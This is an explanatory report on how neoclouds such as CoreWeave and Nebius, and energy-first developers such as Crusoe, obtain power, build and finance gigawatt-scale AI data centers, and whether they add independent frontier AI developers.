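# Neoclouds and Energy-First Developers as Entrants to Gigawatt-Scale AI Compute

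## What are neoclouds and energy-first developers, and what is a gigawatt of AI compute?

Neoclouds are cloud companies that exist mainly to rent out AI chips. CoreWeave is the best known, and others include Nebius, Nscale and Lambda. Energy-first developers start from a source of electricity and build AI data centers around it, and Crusoe is the usual example. Both kinds entered a business dominated by Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and, by some counts, Oracle. The industry calls these firms hyperscalers, after the size of the computing infrastructure they own.

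The chips are graphics processing units, or GPUs, most of them from the American company Nvidia. AI developers use them to train models on large amounts of data and to run the finished models for users, which is called inference. A frontier developer trains models that are at or near the most capable of their time. This takes a very large number of GPUs working together, so who can attempt it depends partly on the supply of chips that are installed, powered and available to rent. Neoclouds may help new organisations reach the frontier if they rent that supply to newcomers. If they rent it mostly to the companies already there, a few rich labs and hyperscalers get more capacity and the number of frontier developers stays about the same.

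### Three layers

The business has three layers. The bottom layer is the owner of a powered site, which includes land, a grid connection or generators, and a building with cooling. The owner may lease out the building with no computers in it, which the industry calls a powered shell. The middle layer is the neocloud, which buys GPUs, wires them into clusters, keeps them running and rents them out. The top layer is the customer, who trains or runs models on the GPUs.

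Long contracts connect the layers. Most of CoreWeave's customers sign multi-year take-or-pay contracts for a fixed amount of capacity, which they must pay for whether or not they use it. These commitments averaged about five years at the end of 2025, according to CoreWeave's *2025 Annual Report*, and the company borrows against them to buy equipment. CoreWeave's backlog, the revenue it expects from signed contracts but has not yet earned, was about $132.5 billion at the end of September 2026, according to *CoreWeave's $2.1B in Customer Advances Topped Its Operating Cash Flow* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Some customers also make prepayments before the capacity is ready, which help fund construction.

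Lenders charge less when the customer is investment grade, meaning that its credit rating is high enough for cautious lenders. When the customer's credit is weaker, a stronger company sometimes offers a backstop, which is a promise to pay for the capacity or take it over if the customer fails to pay.

Customers use the middle layer partly because large clusters are hard to run, though they could in principle buy their own chips and lease a shell to put them in. CoreWeave (2025) told a US Senate committee that a single cluster of 32,000 GPUs may need about 600 miles of fiber cable and 80,000 fiber connections, and that one failed component can slow or end a training run. It also said that clusters typically deliver only 35% to 45% of their chips' theoretical computing capacity. CoreWeave has an incentive to stress these problems because it sells the remedy, but the amount of cabling alone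 gives some idea of the work involved.

Few of these companies operate in only one layer. CoreWeave has mostly leased its buildings, but it told investors in August 2026 that several sites of its own were under construction, with the first due to open later that year (*Q2 2026 Earnings Call*, 2026). Crusoe builds campuses that other companies fill with chips, and also runs a cloud. IREN, an Australian company, owns both the data centers and the GPUs that it rents to Microsoft.

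Roles also overlap among the larger companies. Microsoft, a hyperscaler, is a customer of IREN. Nvidia sells GPUs to neoclouds and also rents some back. It has a five-year contract with IREN for its own research, according to IREN's filings (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026, *Adding It Up*). At the end of July 2026, Nvidia also had $36 billion of commitments backing AI clouds. SpaceX, the rocket company that owns the frontier developer xAI, rents out GPUs to Anthropic and Google, two of xAI's competitors. Labels such as "neocloud" and "customer" are therefore a limited guide to which companies depend on which.

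### Where the companies came from

CoreWeave's founders bought their first GPU in 2016 to mine cryptocurrency, earning digital coins by doing the calculations that keep a coin's network secure. They came to own thousands of GPUs, tried using them for visual effects and then AI, and launched a cloud service in 2020. CoreWeave said in its Senate statement that it had ten data centers and more than 53,000 GPUs at the end of 2023, and more than 250,000 GPUs a year later. It went public in March 2025.

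Crusoe started in 2018 at oil fields. Oil wells often bring up natural gas that no pipeline can carry away, and the operators burn it on the spot. Crusoe put generators and containers of computers beside the wells and used the waste gas to power Bitcoin mining. It later turned to building large AI data centers, and it sold the mining business in 2025.

Until 2024, Nebius was the Dutch parent company of Yandex, the Russian search and internet group. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it sold its Russian businesses to a group of Russian investors. It kept a data center in Finland, many engineers and a large amount of cash, took the name Nebius, and began building an AI cloud under Yandex's co-founder, Arkady Volozh.

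Among the other companies that recur, IREN was a Bitcoin miner and the British company Nscale grew out of one. Lambda, in California, sold GPU workstations to researchers before it rented chips by the hour.

IREN, Crusoe and CoreWeave all mined cryptocurrency before moving into AI, but mining left them with different assets. Bitcoin mining uses specialised chips that are useless for AI, so IREN and Crusoe could carry over only their sites, power and experience of building quickly in remote places. CoreWeave had mined with GPUs, so it could carry over its chips and the knowledge of how to run them.

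Cheap remote power became valuable to AI because training runs can happen far from users, whereas ordinary cloud services usually have to respond to users quickly. Loizeau (2026), in *Building AI data centres at half the cost*, describes neoclouds settling wherever energy is inexpensive and a grid connection is available, such as old industrial land, sites near underused power stations, and former cryptocurrency mines. A company with a good substation therefore had something to sell, even if it had no cloud business.

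### Active, contracted, IT and gross power

The industry measures computing capacity in units of electrical power. A gigawatt (GW) is 1,000 megawatts (MW), roughly the demand of 750,000 American homes, according to a news report that Euronext carried. Companies use gigawatts because power is scarce and because the unit stays the same from one generation of chips to the next. Gigawatt figures are easy to misuse, however, because they can refer to at least four different quantities.

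Active power is electrical capacity that is switched on and available to serve computers. Contracted power is capacity that a company has secured by agreement, whether or not it is running, and for most of these firms it is several times larger than active power. CoreWeave reported 3.7 GW of contracted power at the end of June 2026. That figure excluded more than 1.5 GW that the company might obtain from land with power, options to expand existing sites and letters of intent. Another company could count some of that kind of capacity as contracted and appear larger.

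Nebius uses a third label, "connected" power, for data centers that are fully built. This label falls between the other two, because a finished building may not have its chips yet.

The remaining distinction is between gross power and IT power. Gross power is what the whole facility uses, including cooling and electrical losses, while IT power is the part that reaches the computers. A company that quotes gross megawatts looks bigger than one with the same number of chips that quotes IT megawatts. Cape Fear Advisors noted that IREN's gross power is about 1.6 times its IT power. Companies do not always disclose which measure they use. For instance, when CoreWeave quotes a price per megawatt, it counts the "power required to service clusters", which could be either.

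| Company | Active power | Contracted power | Date and basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave | Over 1.7 GW | Over 4.6 GW | End of September 2026 (Global Data Center Hub) |
| Nebius | 0.8 to 1 GW "connected" (target) | 5 GW (target) | Both targets are for the end of 2026. The company set the first in November 2025 and the second in August 2026 (Euronext for the second) |
| Crusoe | – | 4.9 GW | Company announcement, July 2026 or earlier (Loizeau) |

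The rows are not strictly comparable. CoreWeave's show results, while Nebius's show targets that have changed a lot. In November 2025 Nebius (2025) raised its target for contracted power from 1 GW to 2.5 GW, and by August 2026 the target had reached 5 GW. Crusoe's total includes sites it builds for others as well as its own cloud, so it is a poor measure of how many chips Crusoe itself controls.

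IREN's filed contracts are examples of deals below gigawatt scale. IREN has committed 200 MW of IT power to Microsoft and about 60 MW, apparently gross, to Nvidia. These figures are for capacity sold, which is separate from the power IREN has secured.

CoreWeave probably has far more chips running than any other neocloud. It had about 590 MW active in September 2025, according to CoreWeave's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025), so its active power nearly tripled in a year. It switched on almost 500 MW in the second quarter of 2026. Its chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors that this was more than any other neocloud operated in total, based on third-party estimates that he did not name.

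### How many chips is a gigawatt?

Suppose that a company announces one gigawatt of gross power. At IREN's ratio, 1,000 MW divided by 1.6 leaves 625 MW of IT power.

Nvidia sells its current systems as whole racks, cabinets in which the GPUs share power, cooling and very fast connections. The GB300 NVL72 holds 72 GPUs, and a rack of this kind draws up to 142 kW by Loizeau's figures. An ordinary data center rack draws 5 to 20 kW. At 142 kW per rack, 625 MW can power about 4,400 racks, which hold about 317,000 GPUs.

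That number is an upper limit for the 625 MW, because storage, general-purpose processors and the network between racks also need IT power. It is still more GPUs than CoreWeave ran across all 32 of its data centers at the end of 2024.

The ratio affects the estimate more than any other input. Engineers usually describe a facility's overhead by its power usage effectiveness, the total energy it uses divided by the energy that reaches the computers. Loizeau puts this at about 1.1 to 1.2 for liquid-cooled AI sites, so one gross gigawatt would supply 833 to 909 MW of IT power, enough for 420,000 to 460,000 of the same GPUs. Much of the gap between the two ratios probably arises because power usage effectiveness describes energy used over time, often averaged over a year, while a site's gross capacity has to cover the hottest afternoon with some power in reserve. For an announced gigawatt of capacity,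 the earlier, lower chip count seems the safer guess, though it rests on one company's ratio.

Nvidia's next generation of chips, the VR200, is part of the Vera Rubin line that CoreWeave began to bring online in 2026. Loizeau expects a rack of 72 VR200 GPUs to draw 220 kW, so the same 625 MW would power about 2,800 racks, or 205,000 GPUs.

CoreWeave's fleet provides a rough check on this method. At the end of 2024, the company had 250,000 GPUs on about 360 MW, or 1.4 kW per GPU including everything around the chip. At full draw, a GB300 rack uses 2.0 kW per GPU and a VR200 rack uses 3.1 kW. CoreWeave's figure is lower, as expected for older chips, but close enough to suggest that the method is sound.

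Each year, a gigawatt powers fewer chips but provides more computing power. To add up chips of different generations, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, the standard AI chip of 2023. The conversion rate depends on what is measured. CoreWeave, citing Nvidia, told the Senate that the Grace Blackwell generation, which includes the GB300, trains models four times as fast as the H100's generation. At that rate, 317,000 GB300s would equal nearly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. The fourfold figure comes from the chips' vendor, and comparing raw arithmetic speed gives a smaller multiple.

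### What a gigawatt costs to build

Published estimates run from about $43 billion to $57 billion, and the numbers look closer to one another than they are.

The lowest cost estimate, based on IREN's Microsoft contract, also has the best breakdown. IREN estimates that the data center costs $14 million to $16 million per megawatt, and it is buying $5.8 billion of Dell servers for 200 MW, or $29 million per megawatt. The total is $43 billion to $45 billion per gigawatt, about two thirds of it for GPU servers. This excludes electricity, staff and interest, and is measured per gigawatt of IT power.

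Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in Berlin in October 2026 that a gigawatt of AI infrastructure costs about $50 billion. That total must include the chips, given what IREN pays for buildings alone. But Huang was referring to facility power, and Cape Fear Advisors point out that these comparisons use different kinds of megawatts. Restated per gross gigawatt at IREN's own ratio of 1.6, IREN's cost falls to about $27 billion or $28 billion, little more than half of Huang's figure. Part of the gap may come from newer, more expensive chips, since IREN agreed its server purchase in late 2025, and part from Huang using a round number.

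Bank of America's estimates, also from October 2026, are the highest, at $49 million per megawatt for data centers in general and about $57 million for AI-focused ones. The bank's figures circulate without a breakdown, and it is unclear whether they refer to gross or IT power. About $50 billion per gigawatt is a fair summary of the estimates, but it should be multiplied by a company's contracted power only if it is clear whether the company is counting gross or IT megawatts.

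Loizeau claims that neoclouds build for roughly half the capital cost per megawatt of conventional cloud facilities. This seems to conflict with Bank of America's claim, but both can be true because his savings all concern the building and its equipment. Denser racks need a tenth of the floor space or less, and warmer liquid cooling can eliminate most chillers. Training jobs save their progress at intervals and can restart after a power failure, so operators do without much of the duplicate wiring and many of the backup generators that a bank or hospital would expect. Factory-made modules can also shorten construction from two years or more to about one.

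None of that makes GPUs cheaper. IREN's data center costs about $15 million per megawatt. If a conventional one would have cost $30 million per megawatt, the whole installation would have cost $59 million per megawatt instead of $44 million, so the saving is a quarter. Loizeau himself warns that the savings depend on work that can tolerate interruptions, and that owners may have to refit some sites as customers run more time-critical inference on them.

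Even at the low end of these prices, a gigawatt costs far more than the entrants earn in a year. CoreWeave's 2025 revenue was $5.1 billion, and a gigawatt would have cost eight to eleven times that. Others have to provide most of the money, and they can ask for something in return.

### A test of independence

A neocloud or energy-first developer adds an independent frontier actor if it trains frontier models itself, or if it enables an AI developer to train them without the consent or money of a hyperscaler or a rival lab.

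"Consent" covers any arrangement in which such a company could refuse the capacity or take it away. For example, SpaceX's contracts with Anthropic and Google run to 2029, but either side can end them on 90 days' notice after an initial period. A lab in that position depends partly on a competitor's permission to train its models. "Money" covers investment, prepayments and backstops. A new lab has not entered the market independently if banks lend for its data center because a hyperscaler has promised to pay.

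The test is deliberately stricter than a count of customers. CoreWeave, which was mining cryptocurrency a few years earlier, reported that nine of the ten leading model providers relied on its cloud in 2025. But a lab that would have been at the frontier anyway, using a hyperscaler's chips, does not become an additional actor by also renting from CoreWeave.

Nvidia is neither a hyperscaler nor, for these purposes, a rival lab, so a developer that reached the frontier with Nvidia's money would qualify. But it would still owe its position to the company that makes the chips, supports the clouds that rent them out, and can choose whom to supply first.

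## How do these firms obtain power, and how much of it arrives on time?

Before a neocloud can switch on a GPU, someone has to find land, connect it to electricity and put up a building that can remove the heat. Neoclouds and energy-first developers promise to do this faster than the hyperscalers. They do save time, mostly by starting from sites where someone else has already done the slow part, but they miss their dates fairly often.

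### From land to running chips

These firms first need a site, ideally flat ground near a high-voltage line or a gas pipeline, in a place where the local authority allows heavy industry. The amount of land is rarely the problem. Crusoe's campuses cover about 3,000 acres (less than five square miles) for 4.9 GW of contracted power, according to *Neoclouds* (measuredai, 2026).

The grid application is often the slowest step. A developer asks the utility for a connection of a certain size, and engineers model whether the existing lines and power stations could serve it on the worst day of the year. If not, the developer has to wait for new equipment, often behind other applicants. Nscale planned a £2 billion data center at Loughton in Essex, with Microsoft as the main tenant. Delays to the grid connection pushed the project into the 2030s, according to Slashdot's *Planned UK Data Center Delayed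 Until 2030s Over Power Grid Delays* (2026). Microsoft pulled out in October 2026, according to a Telegraph report relayed by Dina (2026) in *Microsoft reportedly quits Nscale’s UK data centre before IPO*.

The site then needs a substation to step the transmission line's voltage down to a level a building can use. Galaxy's Helios campus in Texas, where CoreWeave is the tenant, takes power from a 345,000-volt line. Manufacturers build large transformers to order, so a site that already has them can be a year or more ahead of an undeveloped one.

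A developer who cannot wait for a grid connection can generate electricity on site, but must then wait for turbines, a gas supply and an air permit. The developer also has to run the power station, which a utility would otherwise do.

The building can be constructed while all of this is under way. Factory-made modules and less backup equipment shorten construction, as Loizeau described, with some loss of reliability. A former bitcoin mine also needs new cooling, because miners mostly blow air over their machines, while a rack of current Nvidia GPUs needs liquid piped to the chips. The new owner or tenant therefore usually keeps the substation and replaces most of the rest.

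Energising is the last step. The utility and the operator switch on circuits in stages and test them, technicians connect the racks, and the customer checks that the cluster works before accepting it. Until then, the neocloud may own billions of dollars of GPUs that bring in no revenue.

### Renting from former bitcoin miners

The quickest way to get power at large scale is to rent a site from a company that used to mine bitcoin there. For example, Ionic Digital, which emerged from the bankruptcy of the cryptocurrency firm Celsius, mined bitcoin at a site in Ward County, West Texas, until the last quarter of 2025. In October 2025 it leased 234 MW there to Nscale for ten and a half years. Nscale planned to install about 104,000 GB300 GPUs and to start serving Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, less than a year after signing the lease.

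In February 2026 the two companies added 89 MW to the lease. Ionic expects to deliver that power in the second half of 2027, roughly a year and a half later. The site, landlord and tenant are the same as for the first 234 MW, but that earlier capacity was already there.

Ionic charges Nscale $65 a month for each kilowatt of gross power. Nscale also pays for taxes, insurance, maintenance and construction, so it is renting little more than land with a working connection. Electricity at the site costs around five cents per kilowatt-hour, so a kilowatt used around the clock costs about $36.50 a month. That is a little over half of what Nscale pays for access to it, a sign of how scarce connected sites have become.

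Other landlords supply more of the finished data center and charge accordingly.

| Former mining site | Landlord and tenant | IT power | Gross power | Rent per IT kilowatt per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ward County, Texas | Ionic Digital to Nscale | About 231 MW | 323 MW | About $90; the tenant pays for construction |
| Denton, Texas | Core Scientific to CoreWeave | 262 MW | – | $100 in the first year; the tenant funds construction and recovers part through lower fees |
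| Lake Mariner, New York | TeraWulf to Fluidstack | 366 MW | About 450 MW | About $153 on average; the landlord builds and pays |

The capacities and the first two rents come from measuredai, which assumes that gross power at Ward County is 1.4 times IT power. The Lake Mariner rent is the $6.7 billion of contracted payments divided by ten years and 366 MW. These rents cover the site and building but not the GPUs.

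The sites also help answer the earlier question of how much gross power reaches the chips. Gross power is 1.23 times IT power at Lake Mariner and 1.52 times at Helios, which has 800 MW gross and 526 MW of IT power. IREN's ratio of 1.6 is therefore high, but close to that of Helios.

Lake Mariner also reuses industrial land. It was a coal-fired power station on the shore of Lake Ontario before it became a bitcoin mine. TeraWulf is now building three AI buildings there for Fluidstack, a neocloud that runs clusters in other companies' buildings. A coal plant leaves behind transmission lines that can carry hundreds of megawatts, but the plant has to close first, and the number of coal plants is limited.

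Neoclouds that lease sites to get power sooner give up control over construction. The Denton site had reached only about 130 MW of its 262 MW by March 2026, more than a year after CoreWeave added the last 70 MW to its lease. CoreWeave could not simply take over the work because Core Scientific owns the site. Core Scientific's shareholders voted down CoreWeave's 2025 offer to buy the company for $9 billion in shares. CoreWeave still leases about 590 MW from Core Scientific across five sites.

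### Generating power on site

Crusoe has gone furthest in the other direction. It has procured 155 gas turbines and engines with a combined nameplate capacity (maximum rated output) of about 3.8 GW. They average about 25 MW each, far less than the turbines in a large utility plant. Many are adapted from aircraft engines. These aeroderivative turbines come largely assembled and start within minutes, and a developer can add them a few at a time as buildings open.

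Sacra's *Crusoe* describes two of the larger orders. GE Vernova is to supply 29 units totaling nearly 1 GW, and PROENERGY is to supply 13 units of 50 MW each by summer 2027. So even the fast route takes time, and most of Crusoe's fleet is still on order. The only large plant that measuredai names as commissioned, at Abilene, has just over 350 MW, about a tenth of the total.

Small turbines burn more gas per unit of electricity than a modern utility plant, which uses its exhaust heat to drive a second turbine. A site without a grid connection also needs spare machines in case one breaks. Developers accept these costs because leaving GPUs idle is more expensive than burning gas inefficiently. With servers at $29 million per megawatt, as in IREN's purchase, writing them off over five years costs about $660 per megawatt for every hour they sit in a warehouse. A megawatt-hour of electricity at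 the Ward County price would cost $50.

On-site gas, usually described as a temporary supply until the grid arrives, can run for years. Crusoe and Blue Energy, a nuclear developer, plan up to 1.5 GW of nuclear power on the Texas coast, with gas from as early as 2028 and reactors by 2031. The gas plant will keep running if the reactors are late.

The obvious objection to gas turbines is their emissions. A simple-cycle gas turbine releases roughly half a tonne of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, so a 350 MW plant running all year would emit about 1.5 million tonnes. It would emit much less if used only as backup. Neighbours tend to worry more about noise and nitrogen oxides, which help form smog.

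The best-known fight over permits involved xAI rather than a neocloud. Environmental lawyers counted 35 gas turbines at its Memphis data center in early 2025, when the county had not yet issued an air permit for any of them. xAI's side argued that temporary turbines did not need one. The county later permitted 15. Other operators that rely on bridging power would lose much of the time it saves if they had to hold a full permit before starting the first machine.

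Nebius's site at Vineland, New Jersey, also needed local approval for an expansion of almost 588,000 square feet with more energy infrastructure. *DA Davidson Slashes Nebius Group* (Prior, 2026) reports that the town's planning board held a special meeting in August 2026 and moved it to a theatre because it expected a crowd.

### Building next to surplus energy

Crusoe became known for running data centers on stranded gas. Of the routes to power, this one has the best claim to using energy that would otherwise be wasted, but its scale is tiny by the standards of frontier AI. When Crusoe sold its oil-field business to the bitcoin company NYDIG, the sale covered more than 425 modular data centers totaling a little over 250 MW, or about 0.6 MW each. A gigawatt would take about 1,700 of these modules, scattered across oil fields without the fast connections that a training cluster needs.

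Hydroelectric and geothermal power in the Nordic countries supports somewhat larger sites. Crusoe uses a campus of about 57 MW in Iceland and a 12 MW campus in Norway that can expand to 52 MW. These sites are useful for renting GPUs to ordinary companies, but their combined capacity is less than half that of one building at the new Microsoft campus in Abilene.

Crusoe runs modular data centers in Nevada on a microgrid, a small local power network, built with the battery recycler Redwood Materials. The microgrid was available 99.2% of the time over seven months, which means about 40 hours of interruption. A training run that saves its progress can tolerate these interruptions, but a company serving a public chatbot would want a second site.

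The energy-first approach changed as it grew. For its gigawatt campuses, Crusoe has to compete with other buyers for turbines, pipeline gas and grid connections.

### Abilene

Abilene, in West Texas, has the largest campus that an energy-first developer has brought into operation. It is the first site of Stargate, the data center program of OpenAI and Oracle. The original campus has eight buildings and a planned capacity of 1.2 GW. Each building has room for up to 50,000 GB200 GPUs, so the campus could hold up to 400,000. This is close to the previous section's cautious estimate of 380,000 for 1.2 GW of gross power.

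Crusoe started building the campus in June 2024. Oracle began delivering racks a year later, and the first part of the campus was live on 30 September 2025, about 15 months after work began.

The site is part of a larger campus that Lancium, a Texas energy company, had prepared for heavy users of electricity, so Crusoe started with prepared land and a place in the grid queue. A joint venture owns the data center project. In October 2024, four months into construction, Crusoe sold 92.3% of the venture to the property arm of Blue Owl, an investment firm. Crusoe kept 7.7% and a development fee of $13 million. Primary Digital Infrastructure, a data center investor, is also a partner.

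JPMorgan is the main lender to the 1.2 GW Abilene project, with $9.6 billion of debt, and Crusoe and Blue Owl are providing about $5 billion of equity. The total is roughly $12 million per megawatt, excluding GPUs. IREN estimated $14 million to $16 million per megawatt of IT power for its own data center. If Abilene's 1.2 GW is a gross figure, Abilene probably costs more than IREN's data center on that basis.

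The on-site gas plant, Longhorn, is part of the generation Crusoe has procured, though partners own some of the power behind Crusoe's campuses, according to measuredai. At just over 350 MW, Longhorn could power less than a third of the finished campus, and the grid has to supply most of the rest.

Oracle leases the buildings, which belong mostly to Blue Owl, for 15 years. It supplies and installs the GPUs and runs them as part of its own cloud. OpenAI, the final user, trains on them. Crusoe's role was to find the power, manage construction and get the buildings open, and it doesn't control the chips or who may use them.

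The rest of the campus has come more slowly than the first two buildings. In June 2026 those two were running and the other six were still under construction, according to ServerNews' *Crusoe набрала контрактов почти на 5 ГВт ИИ ЦОД* (2026), a Russian trade report that drew on Bloomberg. The plan had been to energise all six in mid-2026. Sacra also gives a more modest forecast of just over 700 MW live by December 2026, or about five of the eight buildings. Having two buildings running two years after ground-breaking is still quick for a project of this size, but the gigawatt figure quoted for Abilene described planned capacity for most of that time.

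Microsoft took the space after Oracle and OpenAI gave up an opportunity to expand further. In March 2026 Crusoe announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft next to the original one, with two buildings and an on-site power plant. The buildings will have 672 MW of IT power between them, so each will have more than twice as much as a building on the original campus. The plant will also have a capacity of 900 MW, enough in principle to run the campus without the grid, although some of its generating units will always be down for maintenance.

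The first Microsoft building is due in mid-2027, again about 15 months after the announcement. Crusoe has shown it can roughly meet that schedule for the first part of a campus. This time it also has to finish a power plant more than twice the size of Longhorn, and as of June 2026 construction had only recently begun. Abilene would have about 2.1 GW with both campuses complete.

### Where the schedules slipped

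CoreWeave reported the first widely noticed delay in November 2025. An outside developer was late with a data center, and CoreWeave lowered its expectations for the rest of the year. Equipment kept arriving, and the value of infrastructure CoreWeave had paid for but not yet put into service rose by $2.8 billion in one quarter, to $6.9 billion. CoreWeave told investors that the increase was a direct result of the late buildings.

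The customer agreed to start later and finish later, so CoreWeave kept the full value of the contract. Intrator, its chief executive, expected to make up most of the lost time in the first quarter of 2026. The company passed 1 GW of active power in that quarter, up from about 590 MW in September, which fits his account. During a delay of this kind, a neocloud goes without some months of revenue while it is paying interest, and its customer goes without some months of compute.

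Intrator also told analysts that there was "plenty of power right now" and that the shortage was of powered shells. Nebius's experience a year later suggests that this was too simple. Nebius reported in November 2026 that some capacity from outside developers, including later phases at Vineland, would slip to the first half of 2027, according to ServerNews' *+571 % к выручке за год, капзатраты $40–$45 млрд* (2026). *Bauverzug* (2026), a German market report, attributes the delay to missing power connections. The accounts differ partly in terminology, because a building without a power connection is not a powered shell, even if its region has electricity to spare.

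The Vineland data center is a useful test because Nebius had a reputation for delivering on time. The developer DataOne owns the site and secures the power, while Nebius leases the building and must deliver GPUs to Microsoft in nine stages. The first stage went live in November 2025, two months after the contract. In July 2026 Nebius said it had delivered the latest stage and was on track for the others. The investment bank DA Davidson then visited the site, attended the public hearing and correctly concluded in August that the project might not be complete in 2026.

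Nebius says its customer contracts remain in force, but the delay may still cost it money. Its contract with Microsoft provides for liquidated damages, which are payments agreed in advance for late delivery. Nebius also expects its 2026 revenue to be at the bottom of its forecast range of $3.0 billion to $3.4 billion.

Microsoft's finance chief, Amy Hood, told investors that delays at neoclouds had held the company's spending on AI infrastructure below plan. Microsoft cut its forecast of capital spending for the year by $5 billion, a large sum even for Microsoft, according to ServerNews' *У неооблачных партнёров Microsoft возникли задержки со строительством ИИ ЦОД* (2026), which cites Business Insider. Microsoft's account is useful because neoclouds have good reason to play down their delays, and Microsoft, as their customer, has less reason to exaggerate them.

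Crusoe was working on the paused Wyoming campus, a 1.8 GW site in Cheyenne, with Tallgrass, an energy infrastructure company backed by the investment firm Blackstone. The campus was for a tenant Crusoe has not named. In June 2026 Crusoe said that it had stopped construction at the customer's request, and nothing in its account points to a shortage of power or a late building. A developer that has assembled land and generation on this scale can still depend on one tenant's plans. Crusoe has since left its role as development partner, according to measuredai.

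Crusoe announced its 4.9 GW of contracted power at the same time and said it had reached this total despite the pause in Wyoming. It also quotes a pipeline of more than 40 GW, which includes projects still under discussion with tenants. The Wyoming project is a reason to give that larger number very little weight, because it stopped even though builders were already on site.

Sometimes the tenant that leaves a project is a neocloud. CoreWeave had agreed to anchor a 2 GW campus in West Texas planned by Poolside, an AI model developer, but withdrew after Poolside missed its deadline for bringing the first GPU cluster online. An agreement for a 180 MW expansion in Hammond, Indiana, expired in June 2026.

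Local politics may cause more of this. In October 2026, a Virginia senator proposed a three-year statewide halt to new data centers, according to the trade publication DCD. Virginia has the largest concentration of data centers in the world. A halt there would raise the value of sites that already have permission and power, including those these companies hold elsewhere.

### Contracted power against active power

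CoreWeave is the best case for measuring how quickly contracts turn into working capacity because it publishes both its contracted and active power every quarter. In the third quarter of 2026, it added more than 900 MW of contracted power and only about 200 MW of active power. The previous quarter looked like the reverse, with nearly 500 MW switched on (The Energy Mag, 2026) and little growth in contracts, so the third quarter looks worse in isolation.

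| End of | Active power | Contracted power | Contracted but not running | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 0.59 GW | 2.9 GW | 2.3 GW | 20% |
| March 2026 | Over 1 GW | Over 3.5 GW | About 2.5 GW | About 29% |
| June 2026 | 1.5 GW | 3.7 GW | 2.2 GW | 41% |
| September 2026 | Over 1.7 GW | Over 4.6 GW | About 2.9 GW | 37% |

CoreWeave switched on about 1.1 GW over the whole year, which is almost half of the 2.3 GW it had under contract but not running in September 2025. At that pace, it would take a little over two and a half years to bring the present 2.9 GW online.

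A company has to sign for power long before it can use it, so the gap alone doesn't show whether the power is late. Judging that requires a promised date. In November 2025 Intrator said the overwhelming majority of the 2.9 GW then under contract would be in service within 12 to 24 months. CoreWeave expects to finish 2026 with just over 1.85 GW active, or 64% of that amount after 14 months. It would need about another 750 MW by November 2027 to reach 90%. The forecast still looks achievable, even though at least one large site was late.

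CoreWeave's growth in active power looks slower in the near term, however. Global Data Center Hub notes that after the third quarter, the company raised its 2026 forecasts for revenue, profit and spending, but not for active power. Reaching the forecast of just over 1.85 GW means adding only about 150 MW in the last three months of the year. More than 1.3 GW of the contracted total is outside the United States, including in India, Indonesia and Spain. Global Data Center Hub warns that the main difficulty in India and Indonesia is getting grid connections, transmission and permits on time, none of which CoreWeave controls.

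Nebius has a wider gap between contracted and built capacity. It had 4 GW under contract in November 2026, but its target for fully built capacity at the end of the year, set before the latest delays, was at most 1 GW. The two large campuses it will own, in Missouri and Pennsylvania, are each planned for 1.2 GW and due to receive their first power in October 2027. The first phase in Pennsylvania is 260 MW. Nebius broke ground in Missouri in May 2026, 17 months before first power is due there.

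According to measuredai, every gigawatt-scale campus that the neoclouds own is due to receive its first power in 2027 or later, and nearly all the capacity they run today is in rented buildings. Their record of speed comes mostly from sites of a few hundred megawatts or less where the landlord already had power, so it is weak evidence of how quickly they can power a gigawatt-scale campus on a new site.

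### New capacity, or an earlier place in the queue?

These firms obtain power mostly by reaching scarce sites before others do. The substations at Ward County and Lake Mariner existed before any neocloud arrived, and AI companies outbid bitcoin miners for the electricity. This makes more power available for AI without adding any to the grid. Hyperscalers and AI labs could have rented the same sites. Anthropic has signed a 20-year lease worth about $19 billion for a campus in Kentucky directly with TeraWulf, the landlord at Lake Mariner.

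On-site generation is more plausibly additional, because a campus with its own 900 MW plant does not need to take that electricity from other users of the grid. But factories can make only a limited number of turbines a year, so some of Crusoe's might otherwise have gone to another buyer, perhaps a utility or a hyperscaler building its own plant. Crusoe's flare-gas sites used energy that would otherwise have been wasted, but the company has sold them.

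Without Crusoe, someone would probably have built at a site like Abilene eventually, since Lancium had already prepared the land and Oracle, OpenAI and Microsoft all wanted capacity. But Crusoe had the first buildings running in 15 months. Microsoft has its own data center business and more money than any of these entrants, yet it rents from five of the six neoclouds that measuredai profiles. It would have little reason to do so if it could get the same power by the same date on its own.

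The entrants therefore mainly save their customers time. A plausible guess is that they bring power into service a year or two earlier than a customer starting from an empty site could, less some months lost to delays. That lead is very valuable because a new generation of chips arrives every year. But the early power goes to whoever signed for it before construction began, and at Abilene those customers were Oracle, on behalf of OpenAI, and then Microsoft.

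## Who pays for construction, and what do they require?

A customer who signs before construction begins also helps to finance it, because banks will lend against the customer's promised payments. Global Data Center Hub notes that Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta can build data centers out of their operating cash. A neocloud can't, so it turns to lenders, its own customers and Nvidia. All of them set conditions, which largely determine who gets the GPUs.

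### How a contract becomes a loan

The neocloud signs a take-or-pay contract with a customer before it has the chips. It sets up a separate company, usually a subsidiary with no other business, to hold the contract. The subsidiary borrows money, buys the GPUs, and pledges the GPUs and the contract to its lenders. Once the cluster is running, the customer pays the subsidiary. Typically the subsidiary covers its running costs first, then pays interest and repays some of the loan, and only then passes money to its parent.

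This arrangement stops the parent's other creditors from claiming the chips if the parent gets into trouble elsewhere, and it limits what the parent can lose. Recourse is a lender's right to claim against the parent's other assets when the subsidiary can't pay. A lender without recourse can recover its money only from the chips and the contract. Under limited recourse, the parent guarantees part of the debt, or guarantees it only in certain circumstances.

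GPUs arrive over many months, so neoclouds often use a delayed-draw term loan instead of borrowing the full cost on the first day. The lenders commit to a total sum, and the borrower draws it in stages as bills come due, paying interest on the amount drawn and a small fee on the rest.

IREN's financing for its Microsoft project has all of these features. The borrower is a subsidiary, IE US Hardware 3 LLC, according to The Energy Mag's *IREN Secures $3.6B Financing for Microsoft GPU AI Buildout at ~5.9% Cost* (2026), and IREN itself gives only a limited guarantee. In May 2026 the subsidiary raised $3.65 billion through $2.10 billion in fixed-rate notes sold privately to investors and a $1.55 billion delayed-draw loan. It can draw on the loan until late May 2027 and pays 0.40% a year on the undrawn amount, according to MEXC (2026). Leaving the full $1.55 billion undrawn for a year would cost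 about $6 million, compared with about $93 million in interest if the subsidiary borrowed it all at once.

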